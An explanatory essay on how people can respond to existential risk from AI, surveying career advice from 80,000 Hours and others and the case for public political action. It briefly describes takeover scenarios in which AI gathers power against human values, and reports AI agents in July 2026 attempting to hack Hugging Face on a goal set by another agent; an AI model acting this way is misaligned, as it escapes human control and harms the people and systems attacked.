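# What to do about existential risk from AI: advice on careers, public action and whom to trust

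## The question and the people who answer it

Existential risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For years, mainly a small group of researchers and enthusiasts discussed it. Now people hear about it in the ordinary news, and those who take it seriously soon ask what they should do. Oliver (2026) asks this in *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?* Oliver has a newsletter, lives among Londoners who seem unbothered, and claims no expertise in AI, but keeps hearing serious people put the chance of destruction at ten per cent, or even at one in four. Oliver asks what we can do, what we can say, and what choice a non-expert has but to believe the experts. People who have worked on AI risk for decades disagree about all of this.

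### The concern in brief

Several companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most tasks, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, current trends suggest that they might succeed within the next decade. AI already helps to build better AI, and if each improvement speeds up the next, AGI could arrive with only a few months' warning.

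The feared outcomes vary considerably. In the best-known one, developers build very powerful AI systems before anyone can adequately control them, and the systems gather power while pursuing aims that conflict with human values. In other scenarios, people misuse AI that does what they ask. A small group might use it to seize a state and keep control, or someone might use it to engineer a pathogen. In a slower scenario, called gradual disempowerment, institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems until people have little say in their own future, without any single catastrophic moment.

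Estimates of the likelihood vary widely. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (*There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, 2026). 80,000 Hours acknowledges that others have examined the question seriously and were not convinced. These skeptics reply that AI systems may turn out to be easy to steer, that gradual progress would give researchers time to prevent problems, and that many earlier alarms about new technology came to little.

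### Who gives the advice

80,000 Hours is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways to do the most good. Since 2025 it has focused mainly on AGI, a change it announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. It offers career reviews, a job board, a podcast and free one-to-one advice, and says it has helped more than 1,000 people move into work on AI risk. In September 2026, its *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed AI careers including technical research, policy, computer security, grantmaking, China-related work and advocacy, with American electoral politics listed nearby.

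A lot of advice comes from individuals on two web forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. LessWrong belongs to the rationalist community, whose members work on improving their own reasoning. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a long article in the AI publication Transformer, describes the site as a de facto gathering place for researchers on alignment, the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values. Posts often appear on both forums, and their writers range from well-known researchers to newcomers.

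The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, is the oldest of the advisers. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it about 25 years ago as the Singularity Institute, and many prominent researchers say his writings brought them into the field.

Training programmes take people who have already decided to try. MATS pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Its applications grew roughly twentyfold in three years, Transformer found, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. BlueDot Impact offers free introductory courses, which *Reading and Courses*, one practitioner's personal list, recommends as a first step. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) covers many other funded or free programmes that accept outsiders, most of which don't require a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning. Application windows are short, and many of the winter cohorts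 had already closed by October.

Campaign groups instead ask newcomers to take political action. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and puts a "take action" button under the demand. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier development. Humans in Control is a newer group that organises across party lines. *Announcing Humans in Control* argues that the main thing missing is political will, which large numbers of people working together can supply.

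These advisers are not fully independent of one another. Donors with ties to effective altruism pay for much of the field. By Transformer's count, the best known of these donors, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Transformer itself gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Staff move between the organisations, and many share offices, friends and homes. So if three of these advisers tell a newcomer the same thing, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three unconnected sources.

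### How the usual answer changed

In the summer of 2001, Gordon Seidoh Worley was 19 and had found SL4, a mailing list where much of what later became AI safety began. In *Giving Up on Saving the World*, Worley (2026) recalls talking with Yudkowsky in an online chat about "Friendly AI" and deciding to organise a life around the danger from superintelligence. There were no jobs to apply for. By Worley's account, nobody was yet up to the task, and everyone spent most of that first decade trying to learn to think well enough to say anything useful about AI. Worley could read *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which set out the design features that a benevolent AI would need.

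People could also give money. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax exempt status* records that the Singularity Institute's stated long-term purpose in its early days was to build the first "transhuman" AI itself, so donors were paying to help build the machine as well as to study its safety. By 2004 the Institute had hired a director to cultivate a community with the resources to develop Friendly AI, and had made someone who had volunteered for two years its head of advocacy, according to its newsletter *The SIAI Voice* (2004). An appeal on MIRI's site shows that the Institute was still asking supporters for donations in the summer of 2011, when a group of backers promised to match them up to a total of $125,000.

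That same year the request began to change. *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* reported that the Institute had started a programme with seven research associates and begun writing up open problems so that outsiders could work on them. Over the 2010s the standard answer became to train as a researcher. Universities gave this some respectability, as when the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* gives the fully developed version of this advice, which varies with the reader's talents. Strong software engineers can apply for jobs at once, people who could enter a top-ten doctoral programme in machine learning should aim to lead research, and very strong mathematicians suit theoretical work.

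Towards the end of the decade, two more routes opened, one in policy and one at AI companies. 80,000 Hours had a guide to careers in AI policy by 2017. Some companies left their researchers fairly free. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been relatively well insulated from the commercial side of the business.

Ordinary members of the public had little part in any of this. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field excluded them by design. This changed slowly after 2023, the year Tang and many others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that PauseAI was until recently almost the only organisation doing activism, and that material for a lay audience arrived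 only with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 and a documentary film in 2026. Tang reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies then joined in, signing an open letter in late July 2026 that asked the American government to support international cooperation on how fast AI may improve itself.

By November 2026 the advice had become urgent. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published by 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) tells readers to pick a public action and start this week. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) wants donors to think in terms of weeks. In *Memo*, Grace (2026) proposes a membership group whose members declare an emergency and "make noise" about it.

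The dates are approximate, and the newer answers did not replace the older ones. Someone who asks today may hear all of them: read more, donate, retrain, go to Washington, join a company, phone a representative. Worley, who has given up on saving the world single-handed, still writes to elected representatives.

### Deference, inside views and all-things-considered views

Newcomers also get advice about how to weigh advice, which uses three terms. To defer is to believe something because someone else believes it, without following the argument yourself. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda defines an inside view, roughly, as a clear model and argument that runs from reasonable beliefs about the world to a conclusion without relying on deference. An all-things-considered view is what a person believes after also giving weight to what other informed people think.

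Suppose a brown stain spreads across a bedroom ceiling. The owner sees that it lies under the bathroom and seems to grow after baths, and concludes that a pipe is leaking. That conclusion is the owner's inside view. A roofer looks at the stain and blames the roof. If the owner accepts this merely because roofers know about stains, the owner is deferring. If the roofer points out that the stain also grew during a wet week when the house was empty, and the owner sees why that matters, the owner isn't deferring but changing the inside view in response to new evidence. If the roofer gives no reason, the owner may still think that everything visible suggests a pipe, yet put the chance of a pipe at only one in three because roofers are usually right about ceilings. That estimate is the owner's all-things-considered view, and the owner can hold it alongside the inside view without contradiction.

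The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Independent impression* traces the naming of this distinction to a blog comment by a reader, Rolf Nelson, who regretted that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression", which the Forum still uses to mean much the same thing as "inside view". In 2009, two LessWrong writers proposed that people keep such impressions separate from their beliefs. The economist Robin Hanson responded with an awkward question: if he looked a fact up in an encyclopedia, was it his impression or only his belief?

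Hanson had a point, since hardly anyone works out the whole argument for themselves. The slides *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety* mock both extremes, the person who fully understands every step from first principles and the person who thinks AI safety matters because Yudkowsky says so. Forecasting when AGI will arrive draws on economics, computer hardware, international relations, finance and machine learning, and nobody has mastered all of them. Nanda sees a spectrum, with people deferring on almost everything at first and gradually learning where they are deferring.

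Forecasters use "inside view" in a different sense, and the two are easy to confuse. They mean predicting from the details of the case in hand, as opposed to the outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out. In an example from the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, a team designing an academic curriculum can estimate how long the work will take by studying its own plan and members, or by finding out how long earlier teams took. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that the inside view in this sense produces overly optimistic forecasts because it anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. Forecasters therefore learn to distrust it, while many people in AI safety urge newcomers to develop an inside view in the other sense.

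The same argument can be an outside view in one sense and an inside view in the other. If someone concludes, unaided, that this alarm about technology will probably prove false because most past ones did, forecasters would call that an outside view. The AI safety community would call it an inside view, because the person came up with the argument themselves. From here on, "inside view" always has the community's meaning.

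### Two disputes

One dispute is about what to do. 80,000 Hours thinks most readers of its guide should seriously consider leaving their current work to help advanced AI go well, though it accepts that some have no room for a large change, are better suited to another problem, or find the uncertainty about how to help too great. Wiblin notes that most people cannot switch jobs, and argues that the public as a whole could have an enormous effect, probably larger than that of the AI companies. People within each camp also disagree. 80,000 Hours considers working at a frontier AI company an important option, but one that sometimes has a negative effect.

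The other dispute is about whose judgement to act on. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with people in the field, asked participants to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others, which reflects how highly the community values independent thought. Nanda heard the same message on entering the field and found it so paralysing that giving up seemed close. Nanda now tries hard to form independent views but defers a lot when making big decisions. A commenter on *Ingroup deference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues nearly the opposite, that people should very rarely make decisions using all-things-considered probabilities, which take other people's views into account.

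Each dispute makes the other harder to settle. People who defer must still choose among advisers who recommend different things, while those who want to understand the matter first will need a long time. Nanda compares the task to a doctorate, and reported still being very confused after more than a year of full-time safety research.

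## The case for changing career

The organisation 80,000 Hours begins its argument with the number in its name, which is the hours in a career of forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years. Someone who volunteers two hours a week over the same period gives 4,000 hours, and is probably worse at the volunteering than at their day job. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, made the point about skill in early 2023 in Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century*. Karnofsky wrote that people are generally far better at their jobs than at anything else, so the biggest opportunities to help come from full-time work or from the money it pays.

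Someone who accepts this still has to decide which problem to work on and which job to take to help solve it. 80,000 Hours has a method for each decision.

### Choosing a problem

The method for choosing a problem uses three properties. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, by 80,000 Hours, defines scale as how many people a problem affects, how badly and for how long. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into the problem. Solvability, often called tractability, is how much progress extra effort produces. In 2017, 80,000 Hours replaced its loose scoring of solvability with the percentage of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it. Doubling might cut the damage by 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy, but by 1 per cent where it is slow.

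With definitions like that, the three properties multiply:

*good done per 1% of the problem solved × % solved per 1% of extra resources × % of extra resources per extra person = good done per extra person*

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* suggests that the choice of problem may matter more than anything else for how much good a career does. An example with invented numbers shows why. Two problems are equal in size, and doubling the effort on either would solve 10 per cent of it, but 1,000 people work on the first and 100,000 on the second. One newcomer adds 0.1 per cent to the effort on the first problem and so solves about 0.01 per cent of it. On the second, the same newcomer solves about 0.0001 per cent, a hundredth as much.

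AI risk scores well on this test because so few people work on it. A few dozen people worked on it full time in 2017 and over a thousand did in 2025, according to Aaron Gertler's April 2026 career review for 80,000 Hours. The AI industry is growing even faster, in both money and staff.

The hundredfold gap assumes that each extra person adds the same amount of progress. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the movement favors neglected problems with very little justification. A field may have few people because early work is slow, with no mentors or agreed methods. In that case, the thousandth person to join could achieve more than the tenth. The formula would still hold, but the number of people in the field would be a poor guide to what one more could achieve.

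### Choosing a path

80,000 Hours compares jobs within a problem by their expected contribution, personal fit and career capital. Expected contribution is the average of a job's possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. Personal fit is how well the person would do the work, including whether they would like it enough to stay. Career capital is the skills, experience, contacts and credentials that make a person more useful later. Once readers have some good options, the organisation tells them to narrow the list mainly by fit. People early in their careers may do better to pick a broad skill first.

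Suppose a software engineer with nine years' experience, who writes clearly and likes meetings, is choosing between safety research and technical governance (using technical knowledge to shape policy). The figures below are illustrative.

| | Safety research | Technical governance |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly contribution of a typical good hire | 100 | 80 |
| The engineer's fit, relative to that hire | 0.6 | 1.25 |
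| The engineer's own contribution | 60 | 100 |
| What the next candidate would have contributed | 50 | 60 |
| Difference the engineer makes in the job | 10 | 40 |
| Chance of getting the job | 30% | 40% |
| Expected difference | 3 | 16 |
| Career capital gained by trying | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 18 |

Research is the better path for a typical hire, but governance scores twice as high for this engineer. If the engineer's fit for governance is 0.9 instead of 1.25, though, the governance total falls to 6.8 and research scores higher. Nobody knows their fit for the work before trying it, so advisers recommend short trials before large commitments.

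The row about the next candidate matters just as much, because getting a job achieves little if someone nearly as good would have taken it anyway. Gertler replies that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, which often leaves a large gap between the best candidate and the runner-up. That is plausible, though much of the evidence comes from organisations that would like more people to apply.

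### Who suits which path

Technical research is the path newcomers think of first. 80,000 Hours says it may be the best option for people well suited to it, though it rates its own investigation of the path as only "medium-depth". Mathematicians may also be able to contribute, alongside engineers and doctoral students in machine learning. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) sorts open problems by mathematical field and says that a working mathematician with no experience of AI safety can take them up. In one problem, two programs can read each other's source code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A theorem of logic shows that they do cooperate if they can search through proofs of any length. Levine asks how long a proof the programs must be allowed to consider for the result to hold when their time is limited.

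*How to be an AI safety research engineer* warns that hiring managers won't care about an engineer's skill if the engineer doesn't care about any of the issues. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, an Alignment Forum guide to the field's hardest questions, discourages most readers from attempting them. It argues that stopping research towards AGI is more important, and that even work on enhancing human intelligence would be a better investment.

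Governance and policy careers cover work in government and in the think tanks that advise it. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 created an opening for this work by making politicians and the public more interested in regulating AI. 80,000 Hours says in *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* that it is very uncertain which strategies would be best. According to its *AI policy in the US government*, American federal jobs mostly require citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or travel there often, and skill with people matters as much as knowledge of the subject. The hours are long and many posts depend on which party holds power. 80,000 Hours also thinks these jobs carry a higher risk of accidental harm than most other governance work, and an official may never find out whether a policy did any good.

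The case for a career in information security is unusually direct. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, and a thief who copies the file has the model. Cold Takes warns that such a theft could make almost every other AI risk worse, because the new owner may be much less careful than the old one. Karnofsky thought it plausible that one more good security specialist would help as much as one more alignment researcher. Security is also easier to enter, since beginners can learn from the many security professionals outside AI. It suits people who already have security expertise and people willing to start in a junior job.

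Field-building means recruiting, training and connecting the people who do everything else. Gertler argues for it using the example of BlueDot Impact, a team of seven whose courses have reached over 7,000 people, almost 1,000 of whom now work full time in AI safety. If the courses were responsible for even a tenth of each of those careers, the team has in effect produced about 100 careers, or 14 per member of staff. But the tenth is an assumption. At one hundredth, the total is ten careers, or between one and two per member of staff, and most of the advantage over direct work disappears. The figure of nearly 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with Gertler's estimate that the whole field had just over a thousand full-time workers in 2025. Either the field has grown very fast since, or the two counts define a safety job differently.

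The evidence of a shortage of field-builders is better. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 safety researchers in 2026 but only around 300 people for anything else. The think tank IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised at the same time for someone to help run it. Field-building suits generalists, people who manage others well, and people committed enough to persuade strangers. Jake McKinnon, who led Stanford's effective altruism group, told 80,000 Hours, "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding." The median pay is lower than for technical work, and the experience impresses few employers outside AI safety. 80,000 Hours recommends field-building, but is itself a field-building organisation.

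Operations and communications need the least background in AI. Operations staff handle hiring, accounts, offices and management. Communications staff deal with the press, or write and make videos for the public. Benjamin Todd, cofounder of 80,000 Hours, says in an interview (Qureshi, 2026) that many employers named operations when the organisation surveyed them about their worst shortages. He thinks anyone who has worked in business, or in almost any other field, might have the skills.

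### How the ranking has changed

For years 80,000 Hours ranked the career paths it recommended. 80,000 Hours' *The highest-impact career paths our research has identified so far* (2021) included research, government, non-profits, work for people with unusual strengths, and earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). Within AI, technical research ranked above governance until August 2024, when the two swapped places. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) attributes the change partly to experts' growing excitement about technical governance.

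In April 2025, 80,000 Hours put its main effort into AGI, having ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. It gave three reasons for the shift: AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, laws and norms for it were still unsettled, and the organisation was well placed to bring people into the field before that changed. It would still list other roles on its job board but do little or no research on careers outside AI. It hoped other groups would fill the gap, and pointed to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

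80,000 Hours describes this as a "bet" that may not pay off, and it still doesn't think everyone should work on AI. It has already revised one premise, the timing of AGI. Until January 2026 the announcement referred to AGI by 2030, but the organisation now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

By June 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* no longer had a stated ranking. Instead, it labelled six of its more than twenty paths a "key bottleneck": field-building, grantmaking, pandemic prevention, American electoral politics, technical governance, and scaling organisations, which includes operations. Technical safety research was on the list without the label. The September version of 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* again listed governance first among AI-focused careers, followed by technical research and then field-building.

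A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2023 because technical research topped the organisation's list would have seen governance overtake it within about a year, and would still have been a student when the organisation dropped the ranking. This history strengthens the organisation's case for choosing a career mainly by fit, since a person's aptitudes change more slowly than the list does.

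### Todd's book and the people who are not technical

Todd's *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* came out in May 2026 and distils fifteen years of the organisation's thinking. Explaining its message for readers without technical training, Todd told Qureshi that AI will be something like the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, so making systems behave as intended is only part of the work. Preventing a small group from seizing power with AI requires social scientists and people who understand geopolitics. Protecting against engineered pandemics mainly requires engineers and people who can build companies. Lawyers and philosophers will be needed to work on the legal status of AI systems that might be sentient. Todd still ranks loss of control over AI as probably the most important and neglected danger.

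Todd also addresses a worry about building career capital, which is that AI may soon make a newly learned skill worthless. The book recommends skills that are hard to automate completely, such as managing people and making judgements in messy situations, and skills that make AI itself more useful. Partial automation can raise the value of the tasks that remain. In Todd's example of radiology, AI reads scans well, but reading scans takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and the US has more radiologists than before, earning around $500,000 a year. The effect may not last, so Todd suggests moving to whatever is most valuable at the time rather than looking for a permanent answer. The book's three scenarios for how soon AGI arrives lead to different plans for people at different stages of their careers.

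### Starting now

Todd thinks someone with no background in AI can move into operations, communications or policy within a couple of months, and recommends a three-month plan. It begins with eleven essential readings and a BlueDot course. The newcomer then picks a direction and asks people at promising organisations how the newcomer's skills might help, and what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role. Meanwhile, the newcomer applies widely for both jobs and fellowships, and makes something to show employers.

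Todd calls this last item a portfolio project. An aspiring researcher might repeat a published experiment on a small model. Someone aiming for policy might write a critique of a draft law, and someone aiming for operations might organise an event. An employer with a few minutes for each application can learn more from a finished piece of work than from a statement of concern about AI. The project also helps applicants judge whether the job would suit them, since someone who hates the project will probably dislike the job too.

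Fellowships do much the same with more support. They are short placements, often paid, in which the newcomer works on a project under a mentor. Some are now designed for people well into another career. cleverhack's map gained three such programmes in autumn 2026: a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders, a fellowship for senior security professionals called M3, and an intensive course in Washington for technical people moving into policy. When applications are closed, the map's advice is to fill in the expression-of-interest forms that nearly every programme keeps open.

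Mid-career people may be able to help reduce AI risk without leaving their profession. *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) describes a five-day course for 19 senior lawyers, compliance staff and risk managers from 12 jurisdictions, most of them new to AI safety. They studied how developers train and test models, and where vendors' safety claims fail. Hernandez wants them to use this in their current jobs by writing tighter contracts and asking suppliers harder questions. This weakens the case for changing career, since a company's head of compliance has a say over purchases that a junior policy fellow lacks.

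Moving into AI policy sometimes takes only three months. In *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy*, a programmer recalls assuming in the summer of 2023 that it would take years to build the skills and contacts for a useful post, but found a policy job three months after leaving software. The programmer adds that the story might not generalise. People who looked for three months and gave up are less likely to write about it, so stories like this show that a quick move is possible but not how often it happens.

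Another newcomer, Madeleine L (2026), has published the advice they received rather than the outcome. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* draws mostly on one-to-one conversations at an effective altruism conference in Oxford in September 2026. The shortest suggestion, from someone called Florian, was "Do things. Ideally with other people." According to the notes, working with others is useful because beginners need to revise their opinions as fast as possible, which requires having some first. Madeleine L treats all of the advice as possibilities to test rather than facts. That seems right, because the advice comes from people who mostly got into the field and can't easily tell which of their actions got them there.

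### Karnofsky's jobs, and the case for waiting

Karnofsky's list of jobs predates the rush of 2026 and is more cautious. Karnofsky was not neutral, since Open Philanthropy funded many of the groups in question and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, as the post discloses. But the list includes doubts about most of its entries.

| Job | Whom it suits | Karnofsky's reservation |
|---|---|---|
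| Safety research and engineering | People with technical ability, with or without AI experience | Most people in the field think much of the others' work is useless |
| Information security | Security experts, or people ready to start as juniors | The ordinary security industry has no ready-made answer to the key problems |
| Other jobs at AI companies | Generalists | The work may speed up dangerous AI |
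| Government and think tanks | Generalists | Results probably take a long time |
| Politics | Generalists with a clear view of which politicians to help | Choosing the right politicians is a matter of judgement |
| Forecasting | People with a strong record of predictions | The most useful questions look very hard to forecast |
| Helping others into useful careers | Mostly generalists | None stated |
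| Projects with little guidance, such as drafting safety standards | People who read the description and at once recognise themselves | The project may make less sense in practice than on paper |

Karnofsky's main warning is against rushing into one of these jobs as a mediocre fit. He thinks it is better, if necessary, to stay out of AI work, build skills and wait for a great fit. If the engineer's fit for research were 0.5 instead of 0.6, for example, taking the job would make no difference, because the next candidate would have contributed just as much.

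In the same post, Karnofsky advises readers to "jog, don't sprint", having seen people decide that this was the most important time in history, so they must give up holidays and work around the clock. Karnofsky thinks that how much a person contributes depends on choosing the right job, being good at it and having sound judgement, and that total commitment tends to damage both judgement and health. Karnofsky recommends finding a suitable job and working about as hard as one would at any other.

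This conflicts with Todd's plan less than it first appears to, because trying a career is different from committing to one. Three months of reading, conversations and a small project can reveal a bad fit without giving up much, and Karnofsky too suggests exploring careers before a switch. They still disagree about what to do when the only offer is mediocre. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 of AI that could transform the world "in the coming decades", and the downside of waiting is greater if less time remains.

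### Is any career neutral towards AI?

Some longtermists, who hold that most of what matters morally lies in the far future, think 80,000 Hours is too modest. In their view, no career is neutral towards AI. A superintelligent system could destroy everything a longtermist values or multiply it across an enormous future, depending on its aims, and any other cause looks small by comparison. They conclude that longtermists who put impact above everything else should work on AI or on something that shapes it. This applies even to those who trained as biologists, because the field can also use psychologists, coaches, fundraisers and novelists. Longtermists may still choose other work for personal reasons, as long as they don't tell themselves that it does the most good.

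The first half of this is hard to dispute for anyone who expects superintelligence, but the second half doesn't follow, because AI could affect every cause without every person being able to influence it. Suppose a year of work on AI risk does three times as much good as a year on pandemics, for someone equally suited to both. A virologist who is five times as effective in the laboratory as in an AI job should stay in the laboratory. Someone who believes that AI is a hundred times as important will get a different answer, so the answer depends on how much more important AI is than other risks and how much a person's aptitude for each kind of work differs.

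On the size of the gap, supporters reply that a pandemic or a nuclear war would almost certainly leave some survivors, perhaps enough to start again, while a hostile superintelligence would not. Critics answer that a catastrophe can do lasting damage without killing everyone. A world recovering from nuclear war might build AI later, under different governments and with less care, so people who prevent the war also affect AI. Part of this argument is hard to have in public, because a detailed description of how a virus might kill everyone would be dangerous to publish.

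A weaker version of the claim, which doesn't require a new job, is still defensible, and 80,000 Hours endorses something close to it. People in any field should ask whether their plans still make sense if AI changes the world within a decade, and whether they should aim for results sooner. Todd gives similar advice to people in global health, who could use AI in their current jobs and may see it change their field anyway.

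### Guzey's objection

Alexey Guzey argues against such a career in *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*. Guzey starts from Patrick McKenzie's remark that giving someone a problem as a project gets it solved, while giving it to them as a job keeps it unsolved. A person whose income, reputation and friends all depend on a danger will find it hard to conclude that the danger has passed. Guzey asks what would become of Yudkowsky's career if AI turned out to pose no existential risk. Talented people who take up this work also give up what they would otherwise have done in curing diseases, advancing physics or making art. And Guzey believes that giving something attention strengthens it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky probably did more than anyone to speed up AGI, by inspiring Altman to start OpenAI and by helping DeepMind raise money early on.

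Guzey makes one exception. If an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in ten years, working on it would be "amazing", because the problem would be concrete and people would deal with it and move on. But someone who thinks that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, and that it could kill everyone, believes they face roughly the same situation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI is a concrete danger or, as Guzey puts it, a scary thought experiment. The danger has become more concrete, although the incident Levine cites is a long way from extinction. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents set out to hack the site Hugging Face, a goal that came from another AI agent and not from any human.

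The point about incentives still holds, but it applies to more than one group. Employees of AI companies have careers that depend on the danger being manageable, and they often earn far more. Incentives alone can't show which group is wrong, but they are a reason to discount what either group says about the importance of its own work. That includes an organisation that has staked its strategy on AGI. For an individual, the best protection is to remain able to leave. Karnofsky advises building up the money, friendships and psychological readiness to change jobs, though his aim is to help people seize opportunities in AI. Being able to leave matters especially for field-builders because, by Gertler's own account, their experience counts for relatively little outside AI safety.

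If the field employs a few thousand people, the world seems likely to lose few cures or discoveries in physics, because it has millions of researchers. But Gertler argues that the best people achieve far more than their colleagues, and uses this as a reason to recruit them. If that is true, medicine and physics also lose more when those people leave than one would expect from how few they are.

The objection that safety work draws attention to AI is harder to answer. Gertler acknowledges that some people think the field has done more harm than good so far, for example by advertising how profitable AI could be. He tells readers who agree either to avoid field-building or to support only the work they consider beneficial. But the history Guzey cites is from a time when few investors had thought about AGI. Yudkowsky's warnings may well have helped to launch OpenAI and DeepMind, but investors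 already know about AGI in 2026, and an accountant who joins a safety charity now won't tell them anything new.

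## The case for public action by people who keep their jobs

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had left out the most essential part, what people are supposed to do about it. "Change career" is a poor answer for most readers of a business magazine, because they have skills the field doesn't need, have dependants, or don't want to leave work they like.

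Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours wrote *Feel powerless about AI risk?* for people who keep their jobs. According to Wiblin, large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already think that AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue isn't yet extremely important to them, so politicians can safely neglect it. Politicians fear public opinion, and especially being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. Wiblin thinks the government would act if AI risk became one of the country's top three priorities.

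This only helps if a willing government could do something. Wiblin thinks the US could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty. Only a few thousand people know how to pursue it, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. China might agree to a treaty if it were frightened too. If not, Wiblin suggests technical briefings, then concessions, then threats, with sabotage as a last resort. The last step is much less convincing, since sabotaging a nuclear power's most prized technology could itself start a conflict.

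*How can average people contribute to AI safety* quotes a bleaker view from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research. Hobbhahn describes a public that is acutely aware of AI but powerless, while a few people at AI companies, in government and in the military decide what happens.

Hobbhahn's claim about each person and Wiblin's claim about the whole group could both be true. Suppose a million people campaign and cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average, or 80 per campaigner. If the campaign cut the risk by only a thousandth of a point, each campaigner's share would be 0.08 of a life, which would still be worth a few phone calls. But nobody knows whether the true figure is that high, and it would be negative if the campaign backfired.

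### How much voters care

The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested Wiblin's claim that voters don't yet put AI first. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This doesn't show that AI was their top priority, because a voter can have several major factors, and AI could rank fifth for many of the 56 per cent. The question also combined AI with data centres, and someone angry about a noisy data centre or an electricity bill may have no opinion about superintelligence. Wiblin, writing three weeks after the election, still thought AI was not voters' top priority.

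Local votes show how strongly people feel about data centres. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on them, across ten states, went against the industry.

The candidates' races are harder to interpret. Much of the money in them came from super PACs, American political committees that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest on the industry's side, started with more than $100 million and aimed to discourage regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, write that by mid-October the committee had reported a quarter with no new donations. Gage puts the final spending at $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for groups that want stricter rules. Two of those groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed eleven candidates, all of whom lost.

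Eleven out of eleven is less impressive if the groups chose opponents who were already in trouble, but candidates may care more about the record than about what caused it. A month before the vote, Guardrails Action wrote to candidates that those who didn't commit to safety regulation would face "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The record will make the next such letter easier to believe.

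### Talking, posting and phoning

Three of Wiblin's seven projects need no organisation. One is to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about the danger. People learn which opinions are reasonable from those they trust, so Wiblin thinks a worried person who keeps quiet is wasting influence. He recommends explaining how one's mind changed, sending material to people who are starting to worry, and speaking up in group chats where one has some credibility. A listener might take a full-time job in the field. This applies outside the US and China too, because a smaller country that declared the race an emergency could make it respectable for others to do the same.

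Political scientists have tested whether conversation changes minds, though on subjects other than AI. *Durably reducing transphobia*, published by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in 2016, describes an experiment in which 56 canvassers visited 501 voters in the Miami area. Some voters had a conversation of about ten minutes that encouraged them to see things from a transgender person's perspective, while others had one about recycling. The first group became less prejudiced, and the difference lasted at least three months. Two years later the same researchers pooled 49 field experiments on contact between election campaigns and voters. Their best estimate was that this contact had zero effect on whom people voted for in general elections.

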